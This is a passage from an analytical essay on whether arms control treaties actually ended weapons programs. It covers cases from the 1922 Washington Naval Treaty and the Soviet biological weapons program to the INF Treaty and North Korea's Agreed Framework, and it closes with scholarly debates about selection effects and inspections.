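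In each case a government could also tell its own military that the other side was conceding something. The concessions did not have to be equal or even of the same kind. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for weaker American bases. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and in return for giving up the radar it got only a better chance of a treaty limiting American long-range weapons.

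### Where the effort went

A country that scraps its warships still has the shipyards, the engineers and usually most of the budget. Article IX of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave them a permitted use by letting each country convert two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States converted the battle cruisers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, Japan the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and Britain two lighter ships, the *Courageous* and the *Glorious*. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) argue in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that the treaty encouraged navies to build carriers because they had used nearly all of their battleship allowance and little of their carrier allowance.

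The carrier allowance also grew during the talks. Hughes proposed 80,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 48,000 for Japan. The treaty allowed 135,000 and 81,000, an increase of more than two thirds. Within twenty years carriers had replaced battleships as the most important ships in the Pacific, so the treaty restricted a weapon that was losing importance and left room for its successor. Few people in 1922 could have been sure of this. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft because navies could too easily adapt commercial ones.

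After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, naval competition shifted to cruisers. Hughes had proposed limiting the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but the final treaty limited only the size and guns of individual cruisers, so navies could build as many as they liked. The maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns soon became the standard design. In 1924 the US Senate passed a bill for eight new cruisers, according to Time. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser limits, and the London Naval Treaty set them in 1930.

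The INF Treaty had similar gaps. It covered only ground-launched missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could keep cruise missiles with the same range on ships, submarines and aircraft. It also let each side remove the nuclear device and the guidance system before destroying a missile. The United States reused Pershing II warheads in a new version of the B61 bomb.

NATO also planned a new ground-launched missile with a range just below the treaty's 500-kilometer limit, and a new nuclear missile for aircraft based in Europe. The treaty allowed both, and they would have taken over some of the work of the missiles it had removed. President Bush cancelled the ground-launched missile in 1990 and the air-launched one in 1991, after the communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen and most of the targets for short-range missiles based in Germany were in friendly territory.

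## Programs that ended before the treaty, continued in secret or came back

The Washington and INF treaties ended programs that at least one country would otherwise have continued for some years. The Biological Weapons Convention has a much weaker record. The United States had destroyed its stocks before the convention took effect, and the Soviet Union signed it while expanding its program. Other agreements stopped some activities, but these resumed once a government stopped observing the limits.

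### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and do only defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. By then the United States had disposed of its weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the disposal to 1970–1972 and adds that American and foreign reporters watched it.

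Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons that spring, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, Nixon noted there had been no such review in over 15 years. He called the consequences of biological weapons "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable" and warned they could include global epidemics.

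The military case for the weapons was weak too. Germs take days to make anyone ill, the weather determines where they spread, and they can infect the side that released them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it did not want to show poorer countries that there was a cheap alternative. Nixon promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the chemical stockpile, which the armed forces valued more than the biological weapons. The United States finished destroying that stockpile only in 2023, under a later treaty.

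Treaty talks had begun before Nixon's decision. Britain proposed a draft ban on biological weapons in July 1969, and Nixon endorsed its aims in his announcement. But he asked for no Soviet concession and did not wait for anyone to sign. The United States would almost certainly have destroyed its stocks even if the talks had failed, so the convention did not end the American program. The influence ran mostly the other way, because a ban was easier to negotiate once one of the two superpowers had given up the weapons.

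The convention made Nixon's order somewhat harder to reverse. Without it, a later president could have done so in private, but leaving the convention requires three months' notice and an explanation to the UN Security Council. The convention also binds more than 180 other countries. It has no inspectors, however, so it provided no way to check that the Americans had carried out the order in full. Someone at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order, and this became public during a Senate inquiry in 1975.

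### The blinding laser

The US Army's blinding laser is harder to classify, because the Pentagon cancelled it during the negotiations. The Laser Countermeasure System was mounted on a rifle, and the Army said it was for disabling gunsights and other optical equipment. The Army also said it could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet, according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons*. The two uses were hard to separate, because binoculars and sights magnify the beam before it reaches the eye.

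Sweden proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973. The United States opposed a ban until the summer of 1995, and its Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier was legal. Most of the dates below come from *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) and *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). Peters attended the talks for Human Rights Watch.

| Date in 1995 | Event |
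|---|---|
| January | An American delegate tells a preparatory meeting that a ban is not advisable |
| 31 July | 51 members of Congress ask Defense Secretary William Perry to forbid deliberate blinding |
| 31 August | The military awards a production contract for the laser |
| 1 September | Perry prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently and supports negotiations |
| 25 September | The treaty conference opens in Vienna |
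| 5 October | The Pentagon orders an end to the program |
| 6 October | Delegates agree on a text |
| 12 October | The Pentagon announces the cancellation |
| 13 October | The conference formally adopts the protocol |

So the cancellation came before the treaty, by one day or eight depending on which step counts as the treaty. Arkin writes that it came "in the wake of" the ban. The public announcement of the cancellation did follow the treaty text, but the order came a week earlier. It is less clear who gave the order. Peters names the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but the document she cites is a memorandum to that official from the Secretary of the Army.

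The protocol can't have legally forced the program to end, because it entered into force in July 1998 and the United States didn't join until January 2009. It also exempts lasers used against optical equipment. The American delegation had insisted on that exception, and the Army could have claimed it for its weapon.

The negotiations are a more likely reason the laser program ended. Perry changed the policy about three weeks before the conference, and his spokesman said he wanted the United States to take a lead role. The new policy did not stop the laser by itself, since the Army said later in September that it still planned to produce at least 20, according to the Roanoke Times. The order to stop came in the second week of the conference, while American delegates were settling the wording.

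On the other hand, few people in the military seem to have wanted the weapon. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million over two decades on such lasers without fully fielding one. The Army had dropped an earlier model, C-CLAW, in December 1983, when no treaty was in sight. A spokesman quoted in NZPA-AP's *Blinding-ray cancelled* said it had apparently lost out when the Army ranked its research projects. An Army equipment manager blamed the 1995 cancellation on the "public stigma" of laser weapons, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*.

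Without a conference that autumn, the Army would probably have received the few dozen lasers it had just ordered, but it probably would not ever have bought all 2,500 it planned. The campaign for a treaty and the conference deadline did more to end the program than the protocol's terms did.

The protocol matters more for other countries. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was advertising a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" eyes. The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer weapons designed to blind, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that it does not stop them from developing or stockpiling them. It also has no provisions for verification.

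### A larger Soviet program

The Soviet Union had been working on biological weapons since the late 1920s. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, while the United States was destroying its biological weapons, the Soviet government decided to start a second, much larger program that would use genetic engineering. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and continued its weapons work.

Zilinskas reconstructed the reasons mainly from interviews and memoirs, because the official papers are still secret. He gives much of the credit to the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and worried that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that only the military could get him the money to catch up. Colleagues remembered him saying that the party would pay nothing for ten medicines, "but offer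 one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas says the story may be apocryphal.

Soviet officials also distrusted Nixon. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American program had continued in secret. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a deception campaign by American intelligence may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped.

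The Soviet program employed about 60,000 people at its peak, by common estimates. A plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tons of anthrax in less than a year in wartime. Other institutes worked on plague and smallpox, and a separate branch developed diseases of crops and livestock. Zilinskas calls the Soviet program by far the largest and most sophisticated in the world and says it broke international law for more than 20 years.

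Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organization that the government presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The disguise was good because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. The government kept the program more secret than its nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy, and neither "biology" nor "biological" appears in the two volumes that resulted.

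Outsiders had an early clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and the convention's only formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The program stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described it. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the program in 1992 and publicly admitted that it had violated the convention.

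The convention probably helped a little at that stage, though far less than the collapse of the Soviet Union did. It gave the British and American governments grounds to press Moscow once they had Pasechnik's evidence, much as the ABM Treaty did over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

It still isn't certain that the program ended. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again claim that the Soviet work was purely defensive, and the Defense Ministry's biological institutes are still closed to outsiders. Zilinskas thinks parts of the offensive program continue. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* says only that there is considerable uncertainty about how much Russia has dismantled. The State Department assesses in its recent compliance reports that Russia has an offensive program, which Russia denies.

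### North Korea's frozen reactors

North Korea's plutonium program stopped for a while, with inspectors watching. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, North Korea stopped operating a small reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that separated plutonium from its spent fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and, by a target date of 2003, two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The framework was a political agreement between the two governments, and the Senate never voted on it.

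Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency lived near the site and sealed the equipment. Technicians put about 8,000 spent fuel rods into canisters. The rods contained perhaps 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four to six bombs.

The unfinished reactors mattered more. American intelligence estimated in 2002 that together they could have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about 45 bombs at 6 kilograms each. The reactors might well have been finished late or run badly, but even at a tenth of that rate North Korea would have had dozens of weapons by the early 2000s. Instead it had, at most, the one or two it could have made from plutonium separated before the inspectors came.

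The freeze did not cover uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. In the late 1990s North Korea was buying enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Enrichment needs no reactor and fits in an ordinary-looking building, so the inspectors at Yongbyon could have done their job perfectly without seeing it.

Both sides were unhappy by 2002. The oil often arrived late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only that August. In October American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment and said afterward that it had admitted having a program, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted the small reactor the next month. It exploded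 its first nuclear device in October 2006 and has tested five more. In 2025 outside estimates put its arsenal at around 50 warheads.

Over its eight years, the framework very probably prevented North Korea from building a large plutonium arsenal. By the counterfactual test that is a real effect, even though North Korea now has nuclear weapons. But the framework only paused the program, because North Korea kept the fuel, the plant and the staff on its own territory and could use them again within weeks of the inspectors' departure.

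### Missile defense returns

Supporters of a nationwide missile defense thought the ABM Treaty had made a great difference. Robert Joseph, who managed the withdrawal at the White House, recalled in *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) that the treaty's limits on testing had "severely hampered" President Reagan's plans. He said Reagan and the first President Bush both wanted relief from the treaty but stayed in it because leaving never seemed worth the trouble with allies, Congress and Moscow. Even in November 2001, Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted to stay in the treaty and tell Moscow which tests the United States planned.

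Joseph had a motive to blame the treaty for the slow progress of a technology he believed in, but later events support his main point. On 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty lapsed, the Pentagon broke ground for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska. The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. There are now 44, most in Alaska and the rest in California. Unlike Safeguard's nuclear interceptors, they destroy a warhead by colliding with it. They have hit their targets in a little over half of their tests.

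The 44 interceptors are fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty allowed, but their purpose and sites would have violated it, since Article I forbade a defense of the national territory. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger system, which he later named Golden Dome. It is planned to include interceptors in space, which the treaty had banned outright.

Joseph also argued that fears of an arms race proved false, because Putin reacted calmly and announced cuts in nuclear forces on the day Bush gave notice. He did not mention that the day after the treaty ended, Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, which would have abolished land-based missiles with multiple warheads. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. One was a nuclear-powered cruise missile, much the same idea as Project Pluto, which the US Congress had refused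 to fund in 1964.

### The INF missiles return

According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s, after the INF Treaty's inspections had ended. It tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and at short range from a truck. Through these tests, Russia developed a mobile missile that the treaty banned. The United States made the accusation public in 2014. Russia replied that the missile could not fly more than 480 kilometers.

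Perkovich, in *No Losers*, observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He adds that cheating can signal that one party thinks the agreement has become unfavorable to it. Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way, since China and other neighbors were free to build the missiles Russia had given up. China's missiles also concerned the Trump administration, which withdrew the United States from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

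Sixteen days later the United States launched a Tomahawk cruise missile from the ground in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometers. The test could happen so soon because the Navy had never stopped buying Tomahawks. The Army sent a launcher for them to the Philippines in 2024. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first. The class of missile banned by the treaty has therefore returned, although none of the types destroyed under it have.

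### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Both countries kept modernizing the weapons it covered. In February 2023 Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges over American support for Ukraine but said it would respect the limits, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

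Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. President Trump declined and called for talks that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). Wolf (2026) reported for Fox News that Russia then said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Both countries have spare warheads in storage and room for them on existing missiles, so either could deploy well over 1,550 warheads without building new warheads or missiles.

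The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient" and says no negotiations are taking place. On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the meeting could be a starting point but there was no reason to expect talks soon, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：核军控对话近期不会重启* (2026).

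### What makes a termination last

The speed of each return depended a great deal on what the agreement had left standing.

| What stopped | What survived | After the limit ended |
|---|---|---|
| American ground-launched missiles | Production of a similar missile for ships | Test flight in 16 days |
| American nationwide missile defense | Thirty years of legal research | Silo construction in two days, first interceptor in about two years |
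| North Korea's small reactor and plutonium plant | The buildings, the staff and 8,000 fuel rods | Reactor running in about two months |
| North Korea's two larger reactors | Unfinished structures | Never completed |

The Agreed Framework permanently ended the two larger reactor projects in the last row, although it only required a freeze until the new power reactors were ready. The reactors were left standing, and over eight idle years they decayed until they were no longer worth finishing.

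Demolishing a weapons plant is a more reliable way to end its use than letting it decay, but the government has to want it demolished. When the Soviet Union broke up, the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk was in Kazakhstan, which had no use for it and let American contractors dismantle it. Russia kept the military institutes on its territory and didn't let visitors in, although the same convention applied to both countries.

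South Africa went further than Kazakhstan by dismantling its six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, so the treaty did not end that program either. But membership brought in inspectors, who could compare the enrichment plant's records with the remaining uranium. The government had also lost its reason for having the bombs, because Soviet and Cuban influence in the region was receding and white rule was ending.

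Skills are harder to get rid of than buildings. The United States kept a defensive biological laboratory at Fort Detrick after 1969, as the convention permits, and people there continued to work with the same diseases. Anthrax mailed in 2001 killed five Americans, according to the National Security Archive (2001). The FBI concluded that one of the laboratory's scientists had sent it, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence was not conclusive.

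Knowledge fades if nobody uses it. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material it had last made in the 1980s, to refurbish a nuclear warhead. The factory had closed, almost everyone who knew the process had left, and the written records were poor. Engineers needed several years and $69 million more than originally planned to get the process working again, even though the country was rich and its government wanted the material. A ban that keeps a program shut for a generation could similarly delay a government that wanted the weapon back, but only if no permitted program had kept the specialists employed in the meantime.

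## Whether treaties restrain states or record what they already wanted

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States destroyed its biological weapons before the convention against them took effect, so neither had to give up any of these weapons to comply. Many scholars and officials think most arms control works this way. They reason that governments sign only treaties that suit them, so they comply without much trouble. If they are right, a government's compliance doesn't show that the treaty changed anything.

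This is a sound warning about evidence, but it doesn't show that treaties have no effect, as some critics conclude. A government that signs willingly might still have acted differently without the treaty, because it may want an agreement and intend to build if it can't get one. President Harding wanted naval limits in 1921 and was ready to race if the other powers refused. The treaty suited him because it limited the British and the Japanese as well as the Americans.

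### Choosing easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, gave the selection argument its best-known form. Other scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties even though they face little punishment for breaking them, and had concluded that punishment hardly matters. Downs and colleagues replied that states may comply because the treaties ask little of them. They compared the scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts about the same number of mistakes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. Her comparison doesn't account for the possibility that the orchestras that practiced less switched to easier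 music.

Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to measure a treaty's "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In one illustration of the problem, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. A deal to cut tariffs by 5 percent can last if each country threatens to answer cheating with two periods of full tariffs. A larger cut makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a longer punishment. Even a threat to end the deal forever can support a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but treaties that demand more need heavier penalties for cheating.

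Some Cold War treaties demanded little. The 1972 agreement on missile launchers froze the number of American launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent. The INF Treaty and the 1991 START treaty, which cut long-range warheads by about 40 percent, demanded much more. Downs and colleagues hesitated to credit even these treaties, because the Soviet political system was changing and then disappeared. They wrote that doing so would be like judging NATO's achievement by comparing Germany's behavior during and after the war.

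The Washington Naval Treaty was also demanding, and governments broke it. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20 percent larger than announced. A government has no reason to cheat on a rule it would have followed anyway, so secret violations like these are better evidence than compliance that a treaty required something governments did not already want to do, though they do not show that the treaty worked.

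### Changing course before signing

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure how much of a treaty's apparent effect comes from the kind of country that signs it. She studied a financial commitment rather than an arms control treaty. Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Countries can join the Fund without making this promise, so researchers can compare members that have made it with those that haven't.

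Her data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and the others in 76 percent. Many countries had lifted their restrictions before they signed, so the promise was less effective than this gap suggests. About four years before signing, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent. The Fund usually encouraged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

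Von Stein then used a statistical model to allow for hidden differences between the two groups, such as a government's commitment to free trade. She attributed between 31 and 95 percent of the promise's apparent effect to these differences. By her estimate, the promise itself lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points during a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that the promise mainly screened countries, because joining took enough effort to put off governments that didn't mean to comply.

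In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Beth Simmons and Hopkins (2005) defended Simmons's earlier estimate, which von Stein was revising. They argued that a treaty can both screen governments and restrain them. A government that expects to keep its word is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it would damage its reputation by breaking the treaty if circumstances changed. They also pointed out that a government might lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the change before signing is an effect of the treaty.

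Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model with and without the correction for hidden differences. For the year in which she had found the 13-point effect, the estimate was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it, so the correction reduced the effect by only about a fifth. Most of the gap between her result and Simmons's came from other choices, especially how to handle the passage of time. But the margin of error around the 12.9 included zero, and the effect almost vanished in later years with or without the correction. Simmons and Hopkins found a larger effect when they instead compared signers with similar countries that had not signed.

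The dispute is a reason to distrust any single percentage, including the 95 percent figure. Both sides accept that countries that sign treaties differ from those that don't, so a historian of weapons programs has to look at what a government was doing several years before it signed.

### Arms control between enemies

The strategist Colin Gray often said that arms control works best when needed least. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, repeats the remark and applies it to China and Russia. He points out that the United States neither wants nor needs a treaty limiting British or French weapons. It might want limits on its adversaries, but they are arming because their aims conflict with American ones. In his view, China and Russia are building up their forces to displace the United States and will not bargain those forces away for "stability".

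Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* is more hopeful about treaties, but it similarly concludes from the historical record that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. States have given up chemical weapons far more readily than nuclear ones, although nuclear weapons are much more destructive. Lamberth and Scharre argue that this is because nuclear weapons are more useful to the governments that own them.

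Trachtenberg's main historical example is the ABM Treaty. American officials hoped that limiting missile defenses would persuade the Soviet Union to build fewer missiles, but its largest buildup of missiles able to destroy military targets came after 1972. This is a fair criticism of that hope, but the treaty limited defenses, and the Soviet Union kept to one missile defense site around Moscow. The growth of its offensive forces doesn't show what it would have done about defenses without the treaty.

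His complaint about Soviet motives also counts against the idea that treaties change nothing. He writes that the Soviet Union used arms control to hold back American technology, and exploited the American "penchant to comply" while it cheated. If he is right, the treaties did restrain the United States, which may be a good reason not to sign such treaties.

Gray's remark also leaves out enemies that share an interest. The Soviet Union and the United States were enemies in 1972, but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war and keep other countries from catching up. An essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 agreements as serving these shared interests.

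### How signing changes the choices

A government that signs a treaty makes it harder to change its policy later. Simmons and Hopkins note that ratification requires a coalition, which includes people who want to bind the government as well as people who like the policy. That coalition will object if a later leader tries to leave. This was one reason Reagan and the first President Bush stayed in the ABM Treaty although they disliked its limits.

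A treaty also gives a program's opponents an argument against it. The ABM Treaty strengthened the case against Safeguard, although opposition to Safeguard had helped bring about the treaty.

In such cases, the phrase "what the United States wanted" is misleading because the country had no single opinion. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), John D. Maurer argues that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, and that the ABM Treaty's supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage. When officials disagree this much, a treaty can settle the dispute by recording what one group wanted and preventing another from getting its way.

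Treaties probably matter most because they can assure a government about its rival. A government may keep a program going only because it fears that its rival has one. If a treaty gives it good evidence that the rival has stopped, it can stop too. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that governments kept the laws of war mainly when their enemies did. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democratic institutions sometimes kept a country compliant a little longer, but Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". He studied conduct in wartime, when the pressure to retaliate is greatest, so peacetime treaties may hold up somewhat better.

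### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Statisticians have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 more than other arms treaties. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. More than 190 countries have joined, and only North Korea has left. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections.

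This record may overstate the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined because they wanted to keep the option of having them. Part of the treaty also recorded an earlier agreement. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed between 1964 and 1966 on a form of NATO nuclear sharing that denied West Germany its own weapons, which opened the way to the treaty.

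Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and adjusted for this when comparing members with nonmembers. Members were still significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count of who has the bomb. But a government's general willingness to join treaties may be a poor guide to its private plans for nuclear weapons, which are what the researchers most need to know.

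Quantitative studies disagree about whether the NPT reduces proliferation. A table by Fuhrmann and Lupu, reproduced in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, lists 13 of them. Six associated the treaty with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The CSIS article's full title raises the possibility that the question is "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that the available data could never separate the treaty's effect from other influences.

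Comparing members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with nonmembers may be an unreliable way to measure its effect. Almost every country is a member, so few nonmembers are left for comparison. Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and reclassifying one or two borderline programs can change the results. The comparison can also underestimate the treaty's effect. If a country gives up its nuclear plans because its neighbors have joined, the treaty has worked even if that country never joins, but the country is counted as a nonmember without a bomb.

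### How much inspection is enough

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rivals sign so few arms control treaties. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals that stopped together could save money and remain equally strong. If governments sign whatever suits them, they should sign many more of these treaties. Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation, but a government can show that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman therefore asked why governments so often refuse inspections.

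Coe and Vaynman's model has two countries, one that might arm and a rival that wants to stop it. In each round, the rival either offers terms in their dispute or takes some costly action, such as sanctions, an arms buildup or war. The first country decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the terms. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret, which costs money and works only some of the time. The rival may detect the attempt before the next round, and inspectors make detection more likely. Coe and Vaynman assume that the first country would arm without a deal, so any deal that lasts in their model changes what that country does.

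When the rival relies only on satellites and spies, a deal can last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is the expected gain from one attempt at cheating. λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, k is the cost of trying, and δ reduces the value of anything that comes a round later. On the left, S is the total benefit of having a deal. The cheater may lose it if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and is detected, which happens with probability τ. The more tempting the weapon is, the higher τ has to be.

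Inspectors raise the chance of detecting violations, but they may also learn how a base is defended or how few shells are in storage, and the rival could use that knowledge in a war. A deal with inspectors therefore must also avoid revealing so much that the rival would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two tests can conflict. Suppose keeping the deal is worth 20 to each country. A secret program is worth 60 to the inspected country if undetected and nothing if the rival catches it. The last two columns show what the rival could gain by exploiting what its inspectors learn.

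| Chance of catching a secret program | Average value of cheating | Value of exploiting inspections, few other secrets nearby | Value of exploiting inspections, many other secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42 | 7 | 13 |
| 50% | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| 70% | 18 | 11 | 25 |
| 90% | 6 | 13 | 31 |

The deal lasts only if cheating and exploiting are both worth less than 20. With few other secrets nearby, inspections that catch 70 or 90 percent of secret programs are enough. With many secrets nearby, no detection rate in the table works, because the inspected country would cheat at 50 percent and the rival would attack at 70 percent.

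There are two ways around this. If satellites alone could catch 70 percent of secret programs, the countries would not need inspectors and would reveal nothing extra. They could also agree to a cap instead of a ban, since a few hidden weapons matter less if the inspected country may keep some. If a cap lowered the value of undetected cheating from 60 to 30, a 50 percent chance of detection would make cheating worth only 15, and the deal would work even with many secrets nearby. Coe and Vaynman argue similarly that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero. A treaty that ends a program is therefore harder to check than one that shrinks it.

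One surprising result is that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an enemy, the two countries could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. They could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's example of a country where the two tests could not both be met. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them when sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that guarded him. That service was also responsible for hiding the weapons programs, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it.

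Saddam also had good reason to keep inspectors out. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people on inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict over inspections, the two countries would have avoided the 2003 war. That claim is harder to establish, because some American leaders wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons too.

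Between the world wars, governments agreed to limit battleships but not armies or aircraft. Spies and newspapers could track battleship construction, but checking armies and aircraft factories required inspectors, and France insisted on them. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French had seen the shortage, they might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend them.

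In the INF talks, the United States at first proposed inspections of any suspicious site at any time. American officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to visit secret American factories, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal. The final treaty gave each side's resident inspectors one factory to watch, and the Americans developed a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals were less worried about losing military advantages than about exposing waste and incompetence.

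The Soviet change of mind also weakens the evidence. Gorbachev's government may have judged inspections safe because it had already decided it wanted a treaty. If so, the smaller risk was partly a result of political will and can't fully explain the agreement. Comparing two earlier negotiations gives clearer evidence. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on freezing their long-range nuclear forces, but in 1972 they signed a similar limit. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, whose development depended little on anyone's attitude toward arms control.

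### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

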